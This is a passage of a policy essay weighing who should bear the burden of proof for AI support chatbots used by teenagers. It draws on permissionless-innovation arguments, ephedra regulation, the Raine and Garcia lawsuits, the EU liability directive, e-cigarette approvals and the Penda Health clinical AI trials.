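The American policy analyst Adam Thierer is the best-known defender of this default, which he calls permissionless innovation. In a 2017 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, he defines it as the view that the law should generally allow experiments with new technologies and business models. He thinks an invention should go ahead unless someone can make "a compelling case" that it will bring serious harm, and that people can deal with any problems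 later. In the preface to his Mercatus Center book, *Permissionless Innovation*, he puts the burden of proof on those who favor precaution. He also prefers existing law, especially lawsuits by injured people, to a system of permits.

Thierer's rule is slightly stricter on products than waiting for injuries, because a compelling case could rest on a prediction of harm. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* says the approach also leaves room for testing, certification and even some regulation. But "compelling" is too vague for a regulator to know how strong the evidence must be. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's test as a "concrete, near-term threat", which would be hard to show for a chatbot that might make teenagers lonelier over several years.

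One of Thierer's reasons is that people make technology safer by using it. He points out that planes, trains and cars were dangerous at first, and that a strict precautionary principle would have banned them before engineers could learn from their failures. This is a good argument for machines that crash, because everyone notices a crash and investigators can examine the wreckage. But if a chatbot slowly draws a 14-year-old away from her friends, her parents may notice nothing, or blame her age. Governments also stopped relying on trial and error for planes fairly early. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, and airlines today cannot sell seats on an uncertified plane.

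Another argument for this default, made by Thierer in *Permissionless Innovation*, is that precaution leads to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. Peltzman's finding that companies introduced fewer new drugs after 1962 gives this some support. But how much people lose depends on how many of the missing products would have helped them. A permissive default makes sense when most new products are beneficial or when the harmful ones do little damage, so Thierer may be right about software in general but wrong about companion chatbots for children.

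In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir complain that some policymakers present any precaution about technology as Luddism. Their criticism of the rhetoric is fair, but it doesn't answer Thierer's claim that courts and existing law can deal with harm after it happens. The history of food supplements and the lawsuits over chatbots are better tests of that claim.

### The ITIF report on chatbots and children

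In August 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar case about children. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, the analyst Alex Ambrose accepts that suicides and other violence linked to chatbots show a need for regulation, but wants each rule to address a documented harm. Ambrose proposes that chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services, that parents get better controls, and that a parent be able to set a phone once to tell every app that the user is a child.

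Ambrose opposes bans, age checks for all users, limits on flattery, and any general duty to protect minors from harm. Ambrose objects to a general duty because nobody can say exactly what "harm" covers. Companies that fear lawsuits might therefore stop their chatbots from discussing suicide, eating disorders or sexuality at all, even with teenagers who need help.

The report's other main argument is about lost access. Shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and a chatbot is available at night, when a teenager may have nobody else to talk to. This shows that many people need help, but not that chatbots provide it. In the Limbic trial, for instance, symptoms improved about as much with digital workbooks as with a chatbot. Ambrose writes only that chatbots "could" fill the gap if people use them safely and effectively.

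Ambrose also concedes that the effects of chatbots and AI companions "remain under-researched", and warns that lawmakers who act without enough data may destroy benefits. But without that data, nobody knows how large the benefits are. The lack of data is a reason to leave chatbots on sale only if products are already allowed by default. That default also gives companies little reason to pay for the missing studies, since they can keep selling without them. Ambrose proposes that Congress fund the research.

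Another drawback of waiting for documented harms before acting is that somebody has to suffer them first. Some harms are also harder to document than others. A suicide after months of recorded conversations leaves a transcript and a grieving family who may sue, while a teenager who stops learning how to handle arguments with friends leaves neither. Lawmakers following this approach would therefore tend to act on sudden harms and miss slow ones.

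Users may not correct the problem themselves either. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when those chatbots give bad advice, and treats this as a reason not to ban flattery. The finding seems a better reason to doubt that competition will make chatbots safer, because a company that stops flattering its customers may lose them to one that still does.

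The report is less permissive about the riskiest uses. Ambrose praises a Utah law under which developers test that a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. General chatbots would face more restrictions in conversations about suicide than chatbots "proven to meet the necessary standards". Both ideas require developers to provide evidence, much as a precautionary standard does.

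### Food supplements and ephedra

Since the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, American law has let companies sell food supplements until harm is shown. A company doesn't have to prove to the FDA that a vitamin or herbal pill is safe or that it works. The FDA can remove one from sale by showing that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people follow the label. The act puts the burden of proof on the government for every element of its case.

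There was a reasonable argument for this. People had taken many of these products for decades, and no company would pay for a large trial of a common herb that its competitors could also sell. A rule like the one for drugs might have removed hundreds of harmless products. Congress was more cautious about new ingredients, and companies must usually send the FDA their evidence of safety 75 days before selling one.

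Ephedra is a Chinese herb that contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises blood pressure and heart rate. Millions of Americans took it to lose weight or improve their athletic performance. It was already on sale when the FDA first warned about it, and the FDA took about nine more years to ban it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Health officials begin to receive reports of injuries. |
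| February 1995 | The FDA has more than 100 reports about one ephedra product, Formula One, and warns people not to take it. |
| June 1997 | With more than 800 reports about ephedra products, the FDA proposes dose limits and warning labels. |
| July 1999 | Congress's audit office finds that the FDA based its dose limit on only 13 reports. |
| April 2000 | The FDA withdraws the proposed limits on dose and length of use. |
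| August 2002 | Metabolife, a leading seller, agrees to hand over more than 13,000 customer complaints. |
| February 2003 | Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, dies after taking ephedra. The research organisation RAND publishes a review of the evidence. |
| April 2004 | The ban takes effect. |
| August 2006 | A federal appeals court upholds it. |

Much of the delay came from the kind of evidence the FDA had. An injury report shows that someone took ephedra and then had a stroke, but people who don't take it have strokes too. The FDA didn't know how many people took the product without trouble, and many reports lacked medical records or the dose. The auditors agreed that the reports justified concern, but didn't think they justified the limits the FDA had chosen.

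Trials didn't settle the question either. RAND reviewed 52 of them and found that ephedra or ephedrine helped people lose about two pounds a month more than a placebo did, for a few months, but also at least doubled the odds of problems such as vomiting, palpitations and psychiatric symptoms. Even combined, the trials were too small to detect a serious injury that happened to fewer than one user in 1,000. If one in 5,000 users had a stroke, there would be 2,000 strokes among ten million users, and the trials could easily have missed the risk.

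Metabolife had better information than the FDA. In 1998 the company told the agency that it had received no reports of serious harm. Congressional auditors later counted 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and five deaths among the complaints in its records. These reports were unverified too, but the FDA would have had a stronger case for investigating if it had seen them in the 1990s. In 2006 Congress began to close this gap by requiring supplement companies to report serious injuries to the FDA.

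The FDA finally succeeded by arguing that a risk is "unreasonable" if it outweighs the benefit, so it didn't need to prove how many deaths ephedra had caused. By that test, losing a few pounds for a few months wasn't worth even a modest risk of a stroke. A trial judge in Utah ruled in 2005 that this wrongly forced the company to prove a benefit, but the appeals court disagreed. A regulator can therefore act faster, even under a permissive standard, if the law allows it to weigh harm against benefit. This would make a large difference for a chatbot with little proven benefit.

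### The FDA's wellness policy

Many AI products that people use for their health have a similar default. A 2016 law took software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" out of the definition of a medical device, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. For other products, the FDA's *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, revised in January 2026, says the agency doesn't intend to check whether a product meets the rules for medical devices if the maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses little risk. A company could therefore say that its chatbot helps teenagers relax, sleep or manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder.

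The 2026 revision mostly concerned wearable devices, and it allowed more products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure to count as wellness products. The policy's test for low risk suits physical products better than chatbots. Its criteria include whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body or exposes the user to lasers or radiation. A chatbot does none of these, though the FDA could still decide that one aimed at suicidal teenagers is not low-risk.

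In some ways supplements face stricter rules than these chatbots. A supplement company must report serious injuries, and if it claims on a label that a product affects the body, it must add that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim. No general federal rule requires the maker of a wellness chatbot to do either. According to ITIF, California requires companies that operate companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number measures how often the safeguard worked, but not how many suicidal users the chatbot missed.

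### What an injured family has to prove

Thierer's approach depends heavily on the courts when no regulator approves a product beforehand. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product, and failing to warn people about it, among other claims. Broadly, they have to prove that ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was careless, that this caused Adam's death, and that the family suffered damage. Adam's death leaves no doubt about the damage, but damage would be much harder to show if a chatbot had made a teenager dependent or withdrawn.

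Under strict product liability, a family must prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines rely on a test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Under a second California test, once a family shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

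Both tests apply only to products. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave families to prove negligence. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case about Sewell Setzer, treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), she let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Her decision doesn't bind California courts.

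Chat logs can leave causation in dispute, even though few other products keep a word-for-word record of what they did to the user. Both sides in *Raine* rely on the same logs. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and kept talking while self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold. OpenAI replied, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it.

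All of this could be true. The log records what ChatGPT wrote, but it can't show what Adam would have done without it. For the company to be liable under California law, the defect must have been a "substantial factor" in the death, though not necessarily the only cause. A defect generally doesn't count if the same death would have happened anyway. Suicide usually has several causes, so a company can nearly always point to another one.

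Statistics may not help an individual family, even if they prove that a product is dangerous. Suppose that in a year 30 of every 100,000 lonely teenagers would go to hospital after harming themselves, and that a chatbot raises this to 45. It then causes 15 of the 45 admissions. For any one family with no other evidence, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is only one in three. If courts require "more likely than not", all 45 families lose, including the 15 who should win. In general, if a product multiplies a risk by R, that chance is

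(R − 1) / R

so a product has to more than double the risk before a family can win on statistics alone. (This assumes that the chatbot doesn't prevent any admissions. If it does, the overall rate hides some of the harm.) A regulator doesn't have the same difficulty. It could restrict the chatbot because of the 15 extra admissions without knowing which teenagers they were.

**Access to the evidence.** Nobody has measured R for ChatGPT in a way that would settle these cases, and outsiders would struggle to do so because OpenAI holds the conversations of users who came to no harm, its internal safety flags and its test results. A family may not have even their own child's conversations. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that his family waited three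 months without information while the Lebanese police investigated his devices.

American courts can order a company to hand over documents through a process called discovery, which is slow and expensive. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs predicted disputes over terabytes of data and testimony from many company and expert witnesses. On 3 February 2026 the court ordered 12 cases, including *Raine*, to proceed together and paused them until a judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported the move, which the Raines had opposed. Sharing one round of discovery should save the families money, but it makes the first cases wait for the later ones.

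### Where the chatbot lawsuits stand

Neither *Garcia* nor *Raine* has yet established whether a chatbot caused a death. Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, sued in October 2024. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. The two sides had 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several similar cases. A settlement compensates the family but produces no ruling that other families or a regulator could use.

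*Raine* is now one of 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. On 1 December 2026, 15 months after the Raines sued, The San Francisco Focal still called the choice between "product" and "service" a central legal question.

The threat of losing may have changed the companies' behavior before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been the reason. But these changes are the best evidence in these cases for Thierer's view that liability can protect people without a permit system.

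State governments have avoided some of the difficulty of proving causation by suing over deception. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. To win on deception, a state generally has to show that the claims were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. This approach only works against companies that advertise safety, so a company that made no such claims would be harder to sue.

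### How long proof took against Meta

The social media litigation started earlier and better shows how long this can take. According to *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the federal cases were combined in 2022 and grew to include thousands of claims from families, school districts, states and Native American tribes. A large group of states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023, and their first federal trial began in August 2026.

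Meta settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days later. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta will pay $12 billion, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. It must also limit teenagers' use at night, hide like counts from them by default and distinguish children, teenagers and adults more accurately. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Instagram had been open to teenagers since 2010, and a child who was 13 when the federal cases began was about 17 when Meta settled, so most of the new protections came too late for them.

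James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works." It probably did work, since Meta agreed to changes it had not made on its own. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and roughly $5 billion of the total depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. Meta has an obvious interest in seeing its competitors restricted, but if it is right, suing one company at a time will protect teenagers less than a rule for the whole industry.

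The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, information of a kind that outsiders lacked for years. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, thinks the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may learn little from them.

Individual families and school districts can still sue Meta, but they face the same argument about other causes that the Raines face. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. The violence is relevant if it could explain a teenager's depression. But the most vulnerable teenagers have the most other problems in their lives, so they may find it hardest to prove that a product harmed them.

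### The EU's presumptions

The European Union has kept the burden of proof on the injured person but made it lighter. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use online, so a company can't avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which would cover diagnosed depression but probably not ordinary loneliness.

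Suppose the parents of a 14-year-old find disturbing messages from a chatbot on her phone after she has harmed herself. The directive could help them in several ways:

- If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and safety flags. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It does the same if the parents show that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
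- If the chatbot was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical or scientific complexity, the parents need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes the part they could not prove.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For the ephedra victims, the first two might have mattered most, because Metabolife would have risked losing its case by withholding complaints. Causation would remain difficult for a family like the Raines to prove. A court might not accept that suicide typically follows from a chatbot's failure to end a conversation, and the company could still argue that the teenager's earlier problems explain the death.

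The last presumption helps more in some countries than in others. In some European courts, judges must normally be almost certain of a fact, so letting them accept that it is "likely" lowers the standard of proof considerably. Irish civil courts already decide by what is more likely than not, so the presumption may add very little there.

Companies can also generally avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries can limit this defense. The test is the knowledge available to anyone, so a company can't use the defense merely because it failed to read published research. But if nobody has studied how companion chatbots affect 14-year-olds, the lack of research could protect the company.

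It is also unclear whether a chatbot's words count as part of the product. The directive's introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court ruled that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. A company could argue that its chatbot's replies are information too. Families would have a stronger case if they based their claims on how the chatbot works rather than on any single sentence it wrote. For example, they could point to a safety system that detects a suicidal user and does nothing.

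## Judging a product against what people would otherwise use

A family that sues over a suicide has to show what would have happened without the chatbot. Regulators can ask the same question about everyone who might use a product. Harm reduction starts by comparing outcomes with and without the product, so a product that does some harm can still pass if its users would have been worse off without it.

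### Needle exchange and its critics

In 1984 an organisation of drug users in Amsterdam began handing out clean needles to slow the spread of hepatitis B. As HIV spread, health workers and activists opened exchanges in Britain, Australia and the United States. Most of the people who came would have injected anyway, often with a needle somebody else had used. Giving someone a clean needle for heroin is easier to defend when compared with that alternative than when compared with zero risk.

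*Effectiveness of needle-exchange programmes for prevention of HIV infection* (Hurley, Jolley and Kaldor, 1997) compared HIV prevalence among people who inject drugs in 81 cities. Prevalence fell by about 6% a year in the 29 cities with needle exchanges and rose by about 6% a year in the others. The study was not randomized, so the cities with exchanges may also have been better at preventing HIV in other ways.

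Critics said that syringe exchanges normalise drug use, so existing users might inject more or put off treatment, and other people might start because injecting seemed safer or more acceptable. Early evidence from San Francisco suggested otherwise. Between 1986 and 1992, a period in which an exchange opened there, injections fell from 1.9 to 0.7 a day among the users researchers surveyed, and the share who had only recently started fell from 3% to 1%. But Analisa Packham (2022), in *Syringe exchange programs and harm reduction*, found that more recent American exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18% and that deaths involving opioids rose after they opened. The critics' objection is therefore an empirical claim, and whether it holds can vary between places and periods.

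Meeting the burden of proof did not always change the policy. Congress barred federal funding for needle exchanges in 1988. By 1998 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, could lift the ban if she found that exchanges prevented HIV without encouraging drug use. She announced that year that the evidence showed both, but the Clinton administration kept the ban.

### How tobacco law made harm reduction a burden of proof

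The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 wrote this kind of comparison into American law. A company that wants to sell a tobacco product that wasn't on the market by February 2007 generally needs the FDA's permission. One route is to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (CRS, 2025), a briefing from Congress's research service, explains that the FDA must weigh risks and benefits for the whole population, including how likely existing users are to stop using tobacco products and how likely non-users are to start. If the company hasn't shown enough, the FDA must refuse.

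E-cigarettes can have large effects both on smokers who switch to them and on people who would never have smoked. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) assigned 886 smokers who wanted to quit to either e-cigarettes or products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. Most of the successful e-cigarette users were still vaping, so they had swapped one risk for a smaller one. But more than a quarter of American high school students said in 2019 that they had vaped in the past month, and some of them would never have smoked.

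The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016, when many were already on sale. It delayed enforcement so that manufacturers could prepare applications, and a court eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020. Companies applied for more than 6 million products. Although the law barred the sale of e-cigarettes without permission, companies went on selling them through the years when teenage vaping grew fastest.

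In September 2021 the FDA rejected applications from two companies, Triton and Vapetasia, to sell sweet-flavored e-cigarette liquids. It wanted strong evidence that these liquids helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes did, because sweet flavors attract more young people. If both kinds helped smokers equally, the sweet ones would only add a risk to teenagers. The FDA therefore did not think it was enough for them to be safer than cigarettes. The companies had no randomised trial, no study following users over time, and no other evidence the FDA considered reliable enough.

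The companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after telling them that long-term studies wouldn't be necessary. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the refusals were consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavors, and types of device. It noted that the law gives the FDA broad discretion over what evidence to require. The Court did not decide whether sweet flavors help smokers, or whether the FDA should have set its standard through formal rulemaking.

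The Court also told the appeals court to reconsider whether one FDA error mattered. The agency had called companies' plans for keeping products away from minors "critical", then skipped reading them "for the sake of efficiency". *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeals court overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavored products, ruling that the FDA's standard amounted to a "de facto ban". A regulator of chatbots could avoid some similar litigation by stating, before companies apply, which comparison it will use and which studies it will accept.

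On 5 May 2026 the FDA allowed the e-cigarette manufacturer Glas to sell four flavored pods, including the first it had authorised in flavors other than tobacco or menthol. The FDA (2026) gave the device's lock as the main reason. A buyer must prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working away from the phone, and the app randomly checks the user's identity with biometrics. The company had shown that most adults over 21 could complete the process and that younger people couldn't.

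The evidence that fruit flavors helped smokers was weaker. Citing an FDA memo, Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely during a three-month study. But the mango and blueberry flavors showed no statistically significant advantage over tobacco flavor. Juul and NJOY had shown such an advantage for menthol. According to the memo, Glas didn't need to show any extra benefit for adults because its products were unlikely to attract many teenage users.

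That reasoning is consistent with the law's test. If almost no teenagers can use a product, there is little harm for an added benefit to outweigh. The reasoning depends heavily on the lock working as well in teenagers' homes as it did in the company's research, so the FDA requires Glas to measure and report how well it prevents youth use. *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, 2026) opposed the decision. The FDA also weakened the default that month. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) describes new guidelines that could let more unauthorised products onto the market, and reports that senior officials in the agency's tobacco center hadn't expected them.

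### The net effect of a support chatbot

For a chatbot that offers emotional support, the equivalent of a teenager who starts vaping is someone who would have had better help without it. Suppose N users would have had no other care, and each gains g from the chatbot. Another D users would have seen a counsellor, and each loses L by using the chatbot instead. Then

net effect = Ng − DL

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot gives each of its 1,200 users a benefit of 0.3. A thousand of them would otherwise have had no care, so they are each 0.3 better off. The other 200 would have gained 1.3 from a counsellor, so they are each 1 worse off, even though the chatbot helped them. The net effect is 300 − 200 = +100.

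| Users with no other care | Gain each | Users displaced from counselling | Loss each | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 200 | 1 | +100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 1 | −100 |

The net effect is positive as long as displaced users make up less than g/(g + L) of all users. With these numbers, the limit is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. At that limit, the chatbot does no good overall, but it would still get excellent results in a satisfaction survey, because it leaves more than three-quarters of users better off and the rest may also feel better than they did before.

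A chatbot can also displace conversations with friends or parents. If another 400 teenagers would have had such a conversation, and each loses 0.25 by missing it, their losses cancel the remaining +100. But the chatbot might persuade some users to see a counsellor, which would add to the total.

A company can improve the net effect by making the chatbot more helpful or by drawing fewer people away from better care. Glas did the equivalent of the second by locking out the people most likely to be harmed. A chatbot can ask whether the user has a counsellor and help them book an appointment, though it can't check their access to counselling the way a phone can check an ID. The company would then need to show that users follow through.

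### What young people use chatbots instead of

Trials that compare a therapy chatbot with a waiting list can estimate how people do with the chatbot and without it, but they provide little evidence of how many people would skip counselling once anyone could download the product.

Surveys come closer to showing what people would otherwise use. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, a third of those who had used AI companions said they had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of a person. The companion took a person's place in those conversations, but that person might have been a therapist, a parent or an unsympathetic classmate. The survey also covered companion use in general, and many of the conversations had nothing to do with mental health.

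Other results suggest that many users had little other help for AI to replace. In the English survey by Okechukwu and colleagues, lonely pupils and pupils who often went hungry were more likely to use AI for mental health support. McBain and colleagues found that most young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. They may have had nobody to tell, or the chatbot may have made telling someone seem unnecessary. Which group a teenager belongs to in the equation depends on which explanation is correct.

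Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. About three times as many said it had encouraged their relationships with people as said it had displaced them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites the survey's finding that 3% credited Replika with helping to prevent suicidal thoughts. Both results favor the chatbot, but the students were existing users, and people who had a bad experience may have left before the survey. The students may also be poor judges of whether they would have formed more friendships without Replika.

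Giving some people access before others would produce a better estimate. A school group could introduce a support chatbot in a randomly chosen half of its schools and count counselling appointments in all of them for a year. If bookings fell more where pupils had the chatbot, the difference would be an estimate of D, and nobody would have to imagine what they would have done without it.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

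Some AI products leave existing care in place and try to improve it. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. Green means no concern, yellow means advice, and red means a warning that the officer must read but may ignore.

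*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent doctors, who didn't know which visits had involved AI, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, so existing care left plenty of room for improvement.

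Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the visits. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

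The tool alone didn't reduce errors much. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. A clinic that bought the software without this support might get a smaller benefit.

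A second trial, which measured patients' health, began within days of the first study's end. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

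Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better. Several things could explain why this didn't measurably improve patients' health. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little to improve. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so its standards may have been higher than other clinics'. Clinicians also often ignored the tool. In 1,000 cases with red warnings, reviewers considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%.

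The trial could also have missed rare but important benefits. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), Njeri, a clinical officer, credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. A few such cases among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would hardly change the average, and neither would a few rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients.

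These results support letting clinics like Penda's use the tool. It cost about four cents per patient, reviewers found no serious harm it had caused, and patients still saw a clinician. The results don't support offering patients the same model in place of a clinical officer. The officers could reject the roughly 4% of red warnings that reviewers considered unsafe or inappropriate, but a patient alone with a chatbot may not know which advice to reject.

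### Is something better than nothing?

An imperfect chatbot is sometimes better than nothing for people who can't get care, as companies and some clinicians argue. But it may make some people worse, as when Tessa gave dieting advice to people at risk of eating disorders. "Nothing" may also be the wrong comparison, since a teenager without a therapist may still have a school nurse, a helpline, a workbook or an older sister. A company that chooses the baseline has an obvious reason to choose the weakest one. Triton's e-cigarette liquids looked much better compared with cigarettes than with tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes, and the choice of comparison largely decided the application.

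Even an accurate baseline can be unfair. A 1994 trial showed that a long course of the drug AZT cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV by about two-thirds, but poorer countries couldn't afford it. Researchers then tested a shorter, cheaper course there against a placebo, reasoning that most of the women would otherwise get no treatment. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe objected in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission of the Human Immunodeficiency Virus in Developing Countries* (1997) that these women went untreated because of the drug's price, even though an effective treatment existed. Defenders replied that a placebo trial would show most quickly whether the cheaper course was worth buying. The short course halved transmission in Thailand, but some women in the placebo groups passed on an infection that the long course might have prevented.

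The baseline for a chatbot should depend on the decision being made. A regulator deciding whether to let adults download one can reasonably compare it with the help they would get without it, because refusing permission won't make therapists more available. A school district deciding whether to buy the chatbot could spend the money on a counsellor instead, so its baseline should be the best care the same budget could provide.

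Cheap AI may also change the baseline over time. In the invented example, the district might see how many pupils use the chatbot and cut its counselling service. At the next review, all 1,200 users would count as having no other care, so the calculated net effect would rise from +100 to 1,200 × 0.3 = +360. Yet no user would be better off than the year before, and any pupils who were still seeing a counsellor would have lost that help. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at the care available before the chatbot arrived, although it would then blame the chatbot for cuts that the district would have made anyway.

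The evidence that chatbots displace human care is mostly anecdotal. The National Eating Disorders Association offered the chatbot Tessa while it was closing its telephone helpline, and when Tessa failed, users had neither. That doesn't prove that having a chatbot caused the closure. Shortages of care also long predate chatbots, and decades without a cheap substitute did not create enough pressure to end them. Withholding chatbots to create that pressure would definitely hurt people who need help now, and the funding might never come.

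Holly Dubois, writing for the American Academy, describes a way to use AI while keeping the clinician. From 2020 to 2023, Mindstrong Health Services enrolled more than ten thousand patients, many of them with serious mental illness, in remote care by text, phone and video. Dubois reports that therapists adjusted how often they saw patients based on software predictions of how severe their symptoms were. Engagement was especially strong among women and people in rural areas. High engagement doesn't show that patients recovered, and Mindstrong shut down its care service in 2023, so the model may be hard to pay for. But a public body that buys AI for people who get little care could use the contract to keep clinicians involved in a similar way, by requiring that their number stay the same and publishing it each year.

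## How vulnerability changes the evidence required

The Penda trials tested an AI tool on the kind of patients Penda treats every day. But a company that wants to offer a support chatbot to 14-year-olds usually has evidence only about adults, if it has any. That gap matters more when users are vulnerable, because a failure can harm them more, evidence about other people predicts their outcomes less well, and their consent does less to justify the risk. Each of these differences changes a different part of the burden of proof.

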